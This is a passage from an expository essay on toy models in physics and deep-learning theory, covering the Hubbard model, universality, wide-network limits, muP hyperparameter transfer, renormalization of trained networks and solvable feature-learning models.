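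The textbook model of the hydrogen atom is a different sort of simplification. It describes one electron attracted to one proton and gives the energy levels −13.6/n² electronvolts, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It omits relativity, the spins of the particles and the size of the proton. Physicists can calculate these effects from a more complete theory, quantum electrodynamics, and the largest changes the energies by a few parts in 100,000. They trust the model because it includes nearly everything that matters.

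The model is much less accurate for other atoms. Helium has two electrons, and if we ignore the repulsion between them, the hydrogen formula gives a total energy of −108.8 electronvolts. The measured value is −79.0. A first estimate of the repulsion brings the prediction to −74.8, and letting each electron partly shield the other from the nucleus brings it to −77.5. The simple model is a good starting point because physicists have the full equation for helium, so they know what they left out and can put it back step by step.

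Physicists have fewer guarantees with the Hubbard model, which they use to study electrons in solids. Electrons hop between neighbouring sites of a lattice with strength t, and two electrons on the same site repel each other, which adds an energy U. Elliott Lieb and Fa-Yueh Wu solved the one-dimensional model exactly in 1968. They found that with one electron per site it is an insulator for any U above zero, but conducts when U is zero. The model shows that repulsion alone can stop a current. Real materials such as nickel oxide are insulators, although simple theories without this repulsion predict that they would conduct.

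Physicists have also used the two-dimensional Hubbard model for cuprates, copper-based materials that superconduct at unusually high temperatures. In cuprates, the repulsion U between electrons on the same site is roughly eight times the hopping strength t, so neither is small enough compared with the other for an expansion to be reliable. Simulations published in 2020 found no superconductivity in the simplest version of the model at parameters thought to resemble the cuprates. Simulations published in 2024 did find it, after adding weak hopping between second neighbours. This hopping may therefore decide whether the model superconducts at all, whereas a second-neighbour coupling in the Ising model shifts the critical temperature but leaves the exponents unchanged.

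Experimenters have built the Hubbard model by trapping lithium atoms in a lattice of laser light. In 2017 a group at Harvard saw the atoms' spins alternate across a patch of about 80 sites, as calculations had predicted. Such experiments can show what the model does when the calculations are too hard for computers, but they provide no evidence that a cuprate behaves like the model.

### Understanding without universality

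How much a toy model can teach without a universality argument depends on whether it belongs to a well-confirmed theory. Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann call models embedded if they belong to such a theory and autonomous if they do not. Embedded models can show how something actually happens, because we can use the theory to identify what the simplifications leave out. The hydrogen atom is a clear example. Autonomous models usually show only how something could happen. Vicsek's flocking model is probably autonomous, since no well-confirmed theory of birds supports its rule for turning.

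James Nguyen defends toy models differently. He argues that a model can be accurate without resembling its target, provided that users interpret it correctly. An underground railway map distorts distances, but people who know how to read it don't draw false conclusions about them. On this view, the Ising model represents xenon accurately if physicists read off the critical exponents and ignore the critical temperature. This is a sensible description of good practice, but it doesn't explain how users learn the right interpretation. Renormalization provides that interpretation for the Ising model because it separates universal quantities from the rest. For other models, users need another way to learn which results carry over.

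The most secure alternative to universality is to know the fuller theory of the target and estimate the model's error, as we can for hydrogen, the pendulum and the dilute gas. This can be better than universality because it covers quantities such as energies and periods as well as exponents. It works only when someone can write down the fuller theory and the effects the model omits are small.

Direct comparison with measurements is also a reason to trust a minimal model. In 1964 it was the only good reason to think that the lattice gas was relevant to xenon. However, it supports a model only for the quantities and conditions that someone has tested, or ones close to them. The lattice gas's exponent relating pressure to density at the critical temperature was far from the measured value, and nobody could have predicted this from the model's other successes.

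Researchers can also vary a toy model's details and see whether the result persists. For example, several quite different models of flocking produce large groups that move together, which is some reason to think that real animals need no special mechanism to flock. This kind of evidence is weaker than a universality argument because researchers can test only the variations they think of, and all their models may share the same error. Years of work on the simplest Hubbard model, for instance, could not have revealed the effect of a term it lacks.

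A toy model can also refute a general claim without resembling any real system. Peierls used a two-dimensional model to show that ferromagnetism is possible with short-range forces and Boltzmann's statistics, both of which Ising had suspected of preventing it. This did not establish that iron is magnetic for the same reason.

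## Do very wide neural networks fall into universality classes?

Very wide neural networks do fall into universality classes in some respects. As a network gets very wide, many of its details stop affecting its behavior, for much the same reason that adding many random numbers gives a bell curve, and theorists can calculate the behavior that remains. But most of their results concern networks before training, or networks whose inner workings barely change during training. Physicists have also carried out a renormalization calculation for trained networks, but it differs from the one for magnets in several important ways.

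### Networks and their width

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the sum. A popular activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the inputs to the next. The width of a network is the number of neurons per layer, and its depth is the number of layers. The weights start random. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error with a loss function, and repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shifts. It is one of the hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training.

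A network with one hidden layer of N neurons computes

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

where x is the input, φ the activation function, wᵢ the incoming weights of neuron i and aᵢ its outgoing weight. Before training, the N terms are independent random numbers with mean zero and the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, which is itself a small case of renormalization, their sum is nearly Gaussian when N is large. The outputs for several inputs are jointly Gaussian too, and statisticians call such a random function a Gaussian process. Radford Neal pointed this out in the 1990s. The process depends only on the kernel, the covariance between the outputs for two inputs. If the aᵢ have variance 1, this is

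K(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)]

where E denotes the average over the random weights. The shape of the distribution of the aᵢ has dropped out. The activation function has not, and networks with different activation functions generally have different kernels.

With one hidden layer, the limit is a good approximation at quite modest widths. If aᵢ and wᵢ·x are both standard Gaussian and φ is ReLU, each term in the sum has an excess kurtosis of 15. The output therefore has an excess kurtosis of 15/N, which is 0.15 at width 100 and 0.015 at width 1,000. Each further hidden layer adds roughly the same amount, so a network of width 1,000 with 50 hidden layers has an excess kurtosis of about 0.75. The limit is therefore a good approximation only when the width is much larger than the depth.

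Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points*, describe the infinite-width limit as a fixed point and the 1/N corrections as perturbations around it. They write down the general form of a renormalization flow, with relevant, marginal and irrelevant perturbations, but do not derive it for any actual network.

### Lazy and rich training

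How a very wide network changes during training depends on the factor in front of the sum. If training has to change the output by about 1 and the factor is 1/√N, each neuron's term in the sum only has to change by about 1/√N, because N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. At a width of 10,000, that is a change of 1%. As N goes to infinity, the neurons hardly change at all, although the output still changes by about 1. The network is then almost exactly a linear function of its weights, and training it amounts to linear regression with a fixed kernel. Arthur Jacot and colleagues worked this out in 2018 and called the kernel the neural tangent kernel. Theorists call this kind of training the lazy regime.

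With 1/N in front, the neurons have to change by an amount that does not shrink with width for the output to change by order 1, because N × 1/N × 1 = 1. This rich regime allows feature learning, meaning that the network's internal representations of its inputs change during training.

The difference also appears at finite width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 0.1, its weights grow and cluster around the directions of the three target neurons, but when the output is multiplied by 30, the weights barely move, though the loss still falls.

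Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 that, for a large family of ways to scale the weights and learning rates with width, every choice leads to one of these two regimes unless training diverges or has no effect. This is the closest thing to a classification of wide networks into universality classes. It resembles the central limit theorem, where different divisors lead to different fixed points. However, the starting distribution determines the divisor in that theorem, while the person training a network can choose either regime.

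Theorists can calculate nearly everything in the lazy regime, but it describes most real training poorly because it leaves out feature learning. Simon and colleagues point out that a network that cannot learn features often needs far more data than real networks do.

Residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a running total, also have two infinite-depth limits. If the corrections shrink as 1/depth, the total changes smoothly from layer to layer, while if they shrink as 1/√depth, it follows a random walk. Networks such as transformers, the architecture behind most language models, end up with qualitatively different solutions in the two cases, and it is not clear which limit matters more. The order of limits can matter too. An infinitely wide network can fit a fixed dataset perfectly, so theorists cannot use this limit to explain how a network's loss depends on its size.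 They have to let the data and the width grow together.

Many theorists nevertheless believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to some infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has made it precise or proved it. They suggest it could be refuted by finding a general benefit of finite size that no infinite network could match. In physics, the corresponding step is Wu's argument that a large finite magnet gets close enough to a fixed point.

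### Tuning a small network to train a large one

Large networks are too expensive to train many times, so developers would like to find good hyperparameters on a small network and reuse them on a large one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes this recipe and the role of theory in it. The recipe fails for networks set up in the usual way because their best learning rate falls as the width grows. Yang, Hu and colleagues found a set of scaling rules, the maximal update parameterization (μP), that corrects for this.

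*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) gives three conditions from which the rules follow. As the width N grows, the inputs to each neuron must keep the same typical size at the start of training, and both the network's output and the features in each layer must keep the same typical size during training. For Adam, a common training algorithm, the most important rule is that the learning rate η must be proportional to 1/N. Adam moves every weight by roughly η at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. A neuron in the middle of the network adds up N inputs, so if all its weights shift in a coordinated way, its sum changes by about Nη, which has to stay the same at every width.

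The rule applies only to weights between two layers that both get wider, which *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) calls matrix-like parameters. Vector-like parameters, such as the weights that connect a fixed number of inputs to the first layer, keep their learning rate. A developer who tunes a network of width 256 and then trains one of width 8,192 would divide the learning rate of the matrix-like weights by 32 and leave the other learning rates unchanged.

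In one simple case the transfer is exact, as *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes. Take a network with no activation function, f = (1/N) Σ aᵢbᵢ, and train it on a single example with input 1 and target y. Write e for the error f − y and let the learning rate be ηN. A step of gradient descent changes aᵢ to aᵢ − ηe bᵢ, and bᵢ to bᵢ − ηe aᵢ. If s is the average of aᵢ² + bᵢ², then

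f′ = (1 + η²e²) f − ηe s

s′ = (1 + η²e²) s − 4ηe f

The width N does not appear in either equation. With y = 1, η = 0.1 and starting values f = 0 and s = 2, the successive outputs are 0, 0.20, 0.36 and 0.50, whether the network has ten neurons or a million. The width affects only the random starting values, which differ from 0 and 2 by order 1/√N. So the η that works best for a small network also works best for a large one, apart from those fluctuations.

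Real networks have no such exact equations, but the method works there too. For small transformers trained on text from Wikipedia, Yang and colleagues found that the best learning rate stayed nearly constant under μP as the width grew, but fell under the usual set-up. In 2022 they tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

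The theory does not fully explain this success. It describes what happens as the width goes to infinity, but the method is useful only if the best settings stop changing at a width small enough for tuning to be practical. Keeping activations stable does not guarantee that the best hyperparameters are the same at every width, especially if training takes many more steps than the network has neurons per layer, as it does for modern language models. A general proof remains an open problem, according to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*.

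Transfer also seems limited in long training runs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research that finds transfer works mainly early in training and that extending it requires changes to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Changing the depth also complicates transfer. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) explains that adding layers changes the number of paths through a network and how corrections build up along them. For one type of network, theorists found that the largest suitable learning rate scales as the depth to the power −3/2, so a network four times as deep needs one-eighth the learning rate. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) proposes rules that cover depth, the number of examples per training step and the length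 of training as well as width.

Hyperparameter transfer is probably the best example in deep learning of a small system that stands in for a large one for reasons that theorists partly understand. But it is narrower than universality in physics. The small network has the same architecture as the large one and differs mainly in size, so the method is more like simulating a small block of a magnet to learn about a big block of the same magnet. It also carries over only the training settings, and a well-tuned small model does not reveal what the large one will have learned.

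### Classes of activation functions

Physicists have used the term "universality class" more literally for the activation functions of untrained networks. In their book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin treat each layer of a very wide network as one step of a flow. If K is the variance of the inputs to the neurons in one layer, the variance in the next is

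K′ = C_W g(K) + C_b

where C_W and C_b set the spread of the random weights and of the constants (biases) added to each neuron's sum, and g(K) is the average of φ² when its input is Gaussian with variance K. For ReLU, g(K) is K/2, so without biases each layer multiplies the variance by C_W/2. If C_W is 1.8, the variance after 50 layers is about 0.5% of its original value. If C_W is 2.2, it is 117 times the original. Only at C_W = 2 does the signal keep its size, so the network has a critical point, and depth plays the part that distance plays in a magnet.

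Smooth activation functions also have a critical value of C_W, but there the variance can still drift slowly. Near zero it follows

K′ ≈ K + a₁K²

and the sign of a₁ decides the class:

| Activation function | a₁ | Small variance at the critical C_W |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | stays constant |
| Tanh | −2 | shrinks as 1/depth |
| Sin | −1 | shrinks as 1/depth |
| Swish | 3/4 | grows |
| GELU | 1.91 | grows |

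The equation implies that 1/K changes by about −a₁ per layer, which is a rise of about 2 per layer in a tanh network. Two tanh networks that start with variances of 0.1 and 0.2 have variances of about 0.0091 and 0.0095 after 50 layers, so the difference between them has nearly disappeared. A sin network follows the same 1/depth law with a different coefficient, much as two magnets in one universality class have the same exponent but different amplitudes.

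Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, found a way to cross between classes. They assign each neuron an activation function at random, Swish with probability p and tanh otherwise. In a very wide network the random choices average out, so g(K) for the mixture is the weighted average of the two separate functions. Its K² term has the coefficient 3/16 for Swish and −2 for tanh, and the two cancel when

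(3/16)p − 2(1 − p) = 0, or p = 32/35 ≈ 0.91

At this mixture, a network made entirely of smooth neurons keeps its variance nearly constant with depth, as a ReLU network does. In simulations of networks 500 neurons wide and 20 layers deep, the transition occurred at about 0.83. The formula assumes very small inputs, but the simulated inputs had variance 1. At that variance, a first-order correction for input variance lowers the predicted value too far, to 0.60.

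Lesser and Chowdhury also measured a critical exponent ν of 1 for the depth at which the transition becomes visible. This agrees with their theory, but the agreement is almost guaranteed. Since 1/K changes by −a₁ per layer and a₁ is proportional to p − p_c near the critical mixture p_c, the variance after L layers depends on the product (p − p_c)L, which is what ν = 1 means.

They then trained networks on two standard sets of small images, handwritten digits and clothes. Test performance was best at an intermediate p near the predicted transition. This is weak evidence that the transition helps learning, because the networks had only two hidden layers. Lesser and Chowdhury themselves say that shallow networks gain little from being close to the critical mixture, and mixing two activation functions might help for other reasons.

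Activation functions therefore fall into classes in a sense physicists would recognize, with a flow, fixed points and shared power laws. The classes describe only how the size of a signal changes with depth in an untrained network, and they do not determine what the network can learn.

### When data might as well be Gaussian

Another kind of universality concerns the data and the hidden layer together. Theorists like to calculate with Gaussian random numbers, and in some settings their results also hold for non-Gaussian inputs or for complicated functions of the inputs. The reason is again the central limit theorem. In high dimensions, a weighted sum of many features is often nearly Gaussian even if the features are not, so the error of a simple model depends only on the features' means and covariances.

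Hong Hu and Yue Lu proved a result of this kind for random-feature models, in which the hidden weights keep their random starting values and training adjusts only the outgoing weights. They considered the limit in which the number of inputs per example, the number of neurons and the number of training examples all grow in proportion. In that limit, one can replace the output of each hidden neuron with a constant, a linear term and independent noise, and the training and test errors do not change. For ReLU the replacement is

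φ(h) → 0.40 + 0.50h + 0.30z

where h is the neuron's input, with variance 1, and z is standard Gaussian noise. The coefficients come from averages over a Gaussian h: the mean of φ, the mean of hφ, and whatever spread is left. Any other activation function with the same three numbers would give the same errors, so almost all the detail of φ is irrelevant.

But the replacement is a linear function of the input, so a network covered by this theorem can learn only the linear part of its target, and the rest acts as noise. Universality therefore holds in this case because the hidden layer's nonlinearity does little to help the network learn the target.

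The linear replacement fails if the number of examples grows as the square of the input dimension, because a random-feature model can then learn quadratic functions too. Training the hidden weights can also break it. In 2022 Jimmy Ba and colleagues analysed a single gradient step on the hidden layer. They found that after a small step the Gaussian description still held and the network could not beat the best linear model, but that it could after a step whose size grew with the width.

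In 2023 Maria Refinetti, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt found that image classifiers rely mainly on the mean and covariance of each class early in training, and on more complicated statistics later. Gaussian toy data with the same class means and covariances as the real data can therefore be a good model of early training but a poor one of late training.

### Is deep learning itself renormalization?

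Some physicists have proposed a closer connection, in which a deep network performs renormalization on its data. In the best-known version, published in 2014, Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab claimed an exact mapping between deep learning and a renormalization method of Kadanoff's. Kadanoff's method introduces coarse spins h, couples them to the original spins v through an adjustable function T(v, h), and sums over the original spins. Mehta and Schwab compared this to a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one visible and one hidden layer that learns to reproduce the probability distribution of its data. The hidden units correspond to the coarse spins, and stacking several machines corresponds to repeating the transformation.

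They trained such a stack on configurations of the two-dimensional Ising model near its critical point, with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. Many of the hidden units came to depend on compact patches of the lattice resembling Kadanoff's cells, although the network had not been given a list of which spins were neighbours.

Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick objected that renormalization requires deciding in advance to keep the large-scale features, whereas a Boltzmann machine only learns to reproduce its data. In 2018, Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel made the related point that a machine that reproduces a distribution may retain strong short-range fluctuations that have no effect at large scales. They therefore designed an algorithm to keep the variables that carry the most information about distant parts of the system.

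Satoshi Iso, Shotaro Shiba and Sumito Yokoo tested the analogy more directly, also in 2018. They trained a Boltzmann machine on Ising configurations from many temperatures and passed configurations through it repeatedly. The temperature of the configurations moved towards the critical value, whereas under renormalization it moves away.

The mapping also does little to justify toy models, because even if a network did renormalize its data, this would not show that different networks flow to the same fixed point. Showing that would require a renormalization flow that acts on the networks themselves.

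### Renormalizing a trained network

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, treat the networks themselves as the systems that flow. They consider a very wide network trained to equilibrium by gradient descent with random noise and weight decay. The weights then follow a Boltzmann distribution, with the loss in place of the energy and the noise strength κ in place of the temperature. The paper starts from the Gaussian distribution that the trained network's outputs have at infinite width in the lazy regime.

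The calculation needs something to stand in for fine and coarse detail. The kernel provides it, because one can decompose it into modes, which are patterns over the possible inputs, ranked by a number k. Each mode has an eigenvalue λ_k that measures how strongly it features in the outputs of untrained networks. For many real datasets the eigenvalues follow a power law,

λ_k ∝ k^(−1−α)

Any function that the network computes is a sum of modes with amplitudes f_k, and the target function has amplitudes y_k. After training on P examples, the average f_k is a fraction λ_k/(λ_k + κ/P) of y_k. Modes with large eigenvalues are learned almost completely, and those with small ones are hardly learned at all. The two groups meet where λ_k = κ/P. If the constant in the power law is 1, this happens at

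k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α))

In one of their numerical examples, α is 0.2 and κ is about 3.98. With 1,000 training examples P/κ is 251, so k_P = 251^(1/1.2) ≈ 100. With 500 examples it is about 56. The formulas give these fractions:

| Mode | Fraction learned, P = 500 | Fraction learned, P = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 89% | 94% |
| k = 100 | 33% | 50% |
| k = 1,000 | 3% | 6% |

Ten times as many learned modes would require about 16 times as much data, since 10^1.2 ≈ 15.8.

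The modes well above k_P are analogous to atomic detail. Suppose the list of modes ends at a cutoff Λ. A renormalization step removes the modes between Λ/ℓ and Λ by averaging over their values, then relabels the rest with k′ = ℓk so that the list ends at Λ again. In the Gaussian theory the modes are independent, so removing some does not affect the others. Because the eigenvalues follow a power law, the relabelled list has the same form as the old one if the amplitudes are rescaled, but P/κ becomes ℓ^(1+α) P/κ.

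So P/κ is a relevant quantity with exponent 1 + α, and it behaves like the distance from the critical temperature in a magnet. In the case with 1,000 examples and Λ = 1,000, removing nine tenths of the modes raises P/κ from 251 to about 3,980. The procedure stops there because the highest remaining mode is half learned, and going further would remove modes that the network has learned.

### The quartic term

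A Gaussian theory is easy to solve without renormalization. The method becomes useful when the network departs from it, so Peraza Coppola and colleagues add a term to the exponent of the probability distribution that is roughly

PU [Σ_k (f_k − y_k)²]²

where U measures its strength. It can represent the leading effect of finite width, or an extra term in the loss that is proportional to the fourth power of the error. It is the counterpart of M⁴ in the theory of magnets. But M⁴ only involves the magnetization at a single point, whereas this term squares the total error, so it couples every mode to every other.

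Because of this difference, the effect of U grows at different rates in different parts of the calculation, whereas in a magnet each coupling near a fixed point has a single exponent. The U term pairs amplitudes with the same k, and its contribution is smaller by a factor of ℓ when the two members of a pair fluctuate together. In the simplest case, where the target's squared amplitudes fall off as k^(−2−α), the exponent ranges from 1 + 2α to 2 + 2α, which Peraza Coppola and colleagues call a scaling interval. For α = 0.2 the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4, so removing nine tenths of the modes multiplies the effect of U by somewhere between 25 and 250.

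Since the whole interval is positive, the quartic term is relevant. In the physics argument this counts against universality, because two networks with different values of U become less alike under renormalization. But the flow stops at k_P, which rises as the dataset grows, so more data leaves less room for the difference to increase. If Λ is 10,000, for example, the flow reduces it by a factor of 100 for a network with 1,000 examples, but by only a factor of 10 for one with about 16,000.

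As the dataset size P increases, networks with different values of U therefore approach the same Gaussian behaviour, and their losses fall with the same power of P. This is a form of universality, and it explains why a power law for the loss might hold even when the details of a network change.

Convergence is very slow. In one worked case, with α = 0.2 and squared target amplitudes that fall as k^(−1.3), the slowest-decaying part of the Gaussian loss falls as P^(−1/6) and the slowest-decaying correction due to U falls as P^(−1/3). The relative size of the correction therefore falls as P^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data and reducing it tenfold takes a million times as much. Peraza Coppola and colleagues accept that the corrections may be significant at any realistic dataset size.

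In simulations with 1,000 examples, their theory predicts the average error in each mode better than either the Gaussian formula or a simple first-order correction. It is least accurate for modes near the boundary between learned and unlearned, where its approximations are weakest.

They also used the flow to match two systems of different sizes. Cutting the number of examples from 1,000 to 500 made the errors larger. They calculated which values of κ and U would put the smaller system on the same flow as the larger one, and with those values the errors in the modes the two systems share agreed closely. Without the quartic term, matching the systems only requires halving κ along with the number of examples, so that P/κ stays the same. The calculation gives the correction to this rule when the term is present.

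This is a neat case of a small system that reproduces a large one because renormalization connects them. However, the result depends on strong regularization, with κ large enough to keep the network from fitting its examples closely. In that approximation the theory does not distinguish training error from error on new data, although the difference matters a great deal in practice. Peraza Coppola and colleagues leave the more useful problem, matching networks of different widths, to future work.

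### No agreed measure of scale

This calculation only partly meets the premises of the argument for magnets. It has a space of possible systems that includes networks of different sizes and degrees of nonlinearity, but only those close to the Gaussian limit. Large language models are not known to be near that limit, and the calculation would not apply to them if U were large.

Scale is a harder problem. A magnet has a measure of distance that does not depend on the model physicists use to describe it, but neural networks have several candidates for scale. The central limit theorem uses the number of neurons in the sum, the activation classes use depth, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues use the rank of a kernel mode. They acknowledge that deep learning lacks "a precise, let alone a canonical, notion" of scale. Their choice is sensible because it separates what the network learns from what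 it does not, but the modes depend on both the data and the network. Changing the activation function changes the kernel, so mode 100 of the new network may be a different pattern from mode 100 of the old one, which would leave no common scale for comparing the two.

The exponents have the same dependence. The Gaussian loss falls with powers of P set by α and by the corresponding number for the target. Both numbers can vary continuously, so this theory has a continuous family of fixed points, as in Baxter's eight-vertex model, instead of a few classes labelled by dimension and symmetry. Two architectures share a scaling law if their kernels have the same α on the same data, but the renormalization calculation takes α as an input, so it cannot explain why different architectures would have the same α.

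The model has no locality, the rule that distant parts interact only through what lies between them. Its quartic term links a mode at the bottom of the list directly to one at the top. Because of this and the discrete list of modes, the exponent takes a range of values instead of a single one. The flow equations also depend explicitly on how many modes have already been removed, so they have no counterpart of the Wilson–Fisher fixed point. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes more generally that neural networks need not have the kind of fixed points that produce universality classes.

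The most serious difference is perhaps the number of relevant directions. In a magnet, nearly every detail shrinks under renormalization. In the simplest case of the network theory, every added interaction grows unless someone builds in factors that suppress the higher modes, so the Gaussian fixed point has infinitely many relevant directions. A large dataset masks this growth by stopping the flow early, which is a different mechanism from the one that makes xenon resemble the Ising model. Stopping early makes no detail irrelevant at a fixed dataset size, so a toy network can stand in for a real one only if both have enough data for the corrections to be small.

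The choice of modes also ties the theory to the lazy regime, where the kernel stays fixed during training and so does the ranking of the modes. In the rich regime the kernel changes as the network learns, so a mode that counts as fine detail at the start of training may rank among the first few by the end.

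## Is there a minimal model for networks that learn their own features?

Nobody has found a model that does for feature learning what the Ising model does for magnets and fluids. Theorists can solve several toy models in which a network's internal representations change during training, but each covers a narrow case. The most general candidate, from August 2026, covers many architectures, but only while the weights are small.

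Simon and colleagues argue that these partial results will grow into a theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would start from the equations of training and predict aggregate quantities such as the loss, without following individual weights. They are optimistic partly because experimenters choose the update rule and can record every weight and gradient, whereas physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observation. The problem is hard because the equations are nonlinear and involve billions of interacting variables.

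The programme draws heavily on physics. Simon and colleagues include a table comparing solvable networks to the harmonic oscillator, the hydrogen atom and the Ising model. Physicists can explain why and where each of these models works, whereas Simon and colleagues value solvable networks mainly for intuition about what to look for in real ones. They also concede that each nonlinear toy model captures only part of learning and that "no unified framework has emerged."

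### Deep linear networks

The classic solvable case is the deep linear network, a neural network without activation functions:

f(x) = W_L … W₂W₁x

Each W is a layer's matrix of weights. The network can only compute linear functions of its input, as a single matrix could, but it trains quite differently because its output depends on products of weights.

Take the smallest example, with one weight a in the first layer, one weight b in the second, and a target s for their product. The loss is ½(s − ab)². If the training steps are very small, the weights follow

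da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

These equations keep a² − b² constant, so weights that start equal stay equal. Their product z = ab then obeys

dz/dt = 2z(s − z)

While z is small, it grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so a network with tiny weights learns almost nothing for a while and then learns quickly. In 2014 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed that a two-layer linear network of any width splits into independent equations like this one. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights aligned with the task. Each equation governs one mode, a pattern that links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs, and s is the strength of that link in the data. For three modes, the equation gives these times:

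| Strength s | Time to rise from 10% to 90% | Half learned if z starts at 0.01 | Half learned if z starts at 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 3.63 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.30 | 6.91 |

With a starting value of 0.01, the modes rise at overlapping times and the loss falls fairly smoothly. With 10⁻⁶, each mode is nearly learned before the next starts to rise, so the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus. In the lazy regime, where the features stay fixed, every mode starts improving at once. Deep linear networks show one clear effect of feature learning, and nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

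### One quadratic form for many architectures

*Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of solution to other architectures by starting from a symmetry, as Landau did for magnets. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. The same holds for the channels of a convolutional network, the attention heads of a transformer, and the experts in a mixture of experts (a layer that combines the outputs of several small networks). Ziyin and colleagues call all of these units neurons.

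Let w_i be the list of all the weights that belong to neuron i, and let W be the matrix with these lists as its columns. The theorem has two further assumptions. The output must be a smooth function of the weights, and if all of one neuron's weights are zero, a small change to them must have no first-order effect. The output for an input x is then

f(W) = f(0) + Tr[WWᵀA(x)] + terms of third order and higher

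where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

The proof is a Taylor expansion around W = 0. The first-order terms vanish by the last assumption, and so do the products of weights from two different neurons. That leaves a quadratic expression for each neuron, w_iᵀA(x)w_i. Because the neurons are interchangeable, the matrix A(x) must be the same for all of them. It is the only place where the architecture enters. These are the leading terms for four kinds of layer:

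| Layer | Leading term | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron, Σ vᵢφ(uᵢ·x) | φ′(0) Σ vᵢ(uᵢ·x) | The curvature of the activation function φ |
| Convolution, summed over patches of the input | The same, with x replaced by the sum of the patches | Any effect of how the patches differ |
| Attention | Σ vᵢᵀVᵢx̄, with x̄ the average of the tokens | The query and key weights |
| Mixture of experts, Σ ψ(rᵢ·x)E(x; Θᵢ) | ψ′(0) Σ (rᵢ·x)(Θᵢ·G(x)), with G the gradient of an expert at zero weights | The curvature of the gate ψ and of the experts |

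The attention result is the most surprising, because to leading order the part of the head that selects what to attend to is missing. An attention head takes in a sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text. Its query and key weights determine how much each token counts, and its value weights V determine what information to pass on. When all the weights are tiny, every token gets nearly the same score, so to leading order the head averages them. The first correction to this average contains a query weight and a key weight, and the head multiplies it by a value weight and an output weight, so queries and keys first appear in terms with four weights.

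The perceptron's leading term is a two-layer linear network, which Saxe and colleagues had already solved. This network is therefore the perceptron's minimal model, and the activation function matters only through its slope at zero. Ziyin and colleagues list seventeen special cases of the same form, most of which researchers had studied separately.

Training this form requires tracking the matrix M = WWᵀ instead of the individual weights. The size of M depends on the number of weights per neuron, not on the number of neurons. For a perceptron that reads images of 784 pixels, each neuron has 785 weights and M has 308,505 independent entries, far more than the two relevant variables of a magnet.

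A very wide quadratic form therefore has a smaller equivalent. In the image example, 786 neurons are enough to match a million. If A and the learning rate are rescaled, the small model makes the same predictions on the training data at every step. Hyperparameter transfer between real networks only carries over good settings, whereas this result covers the whole course of training. But the result is for the quadratic form, so it applies to a real network only to the extent that the quadratic form approximates that network.

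### Features that compete

The equation for M is still too hard to solve in general. It simplifies if the matrices A(x) for all the training examples share the same eigenvectors. Each eigenvector then defines a feature, and the amount z_k of feature k in M follows

dz_k/dt = (r_k − Σ_j C_kj z_j) z_k

This is the generalized Lotka–Volterra equation, which ecologists use to describe populations of competing species. Here r_k measures how well feature k matches the target, and C_kj measures how much features k and j overlap in the data. Two features with positive overlap compete, because once one has explained part of the target, the other has less left to explain.

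If the features do not overlap, each one follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode of a deep linear network. A feature that starts at size ε becomes active at a time of about

t_k ≈ (1/r_k) ln(1/ε)

The gaps between these times grow without limit as ε goes to zero, while each rise takes as long as before. Ziyin and colleagues compare ln(1/ε) to the number of atoms in a magnet, since transitions become perfectly sharp only when these quantities are infinite. The gaps grow in proportion to ln(1/ε), so reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles them.

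With many features, the steps can merge into a smooth curve. Suppose r_k falls as k^(−a) and feature k contributes an amount proportional to k^(−c) to the loss. At time t, measured in units of ln(1/ε), the network has learned the features up to roughly k = t^(1/a). The remaining loss is the sum of the contributions from later features, which is proportional to t^(−(c−1)/a). If a and c are both 2, the loss is proportional to one over the square root of time, so halving it takes four times as much training.

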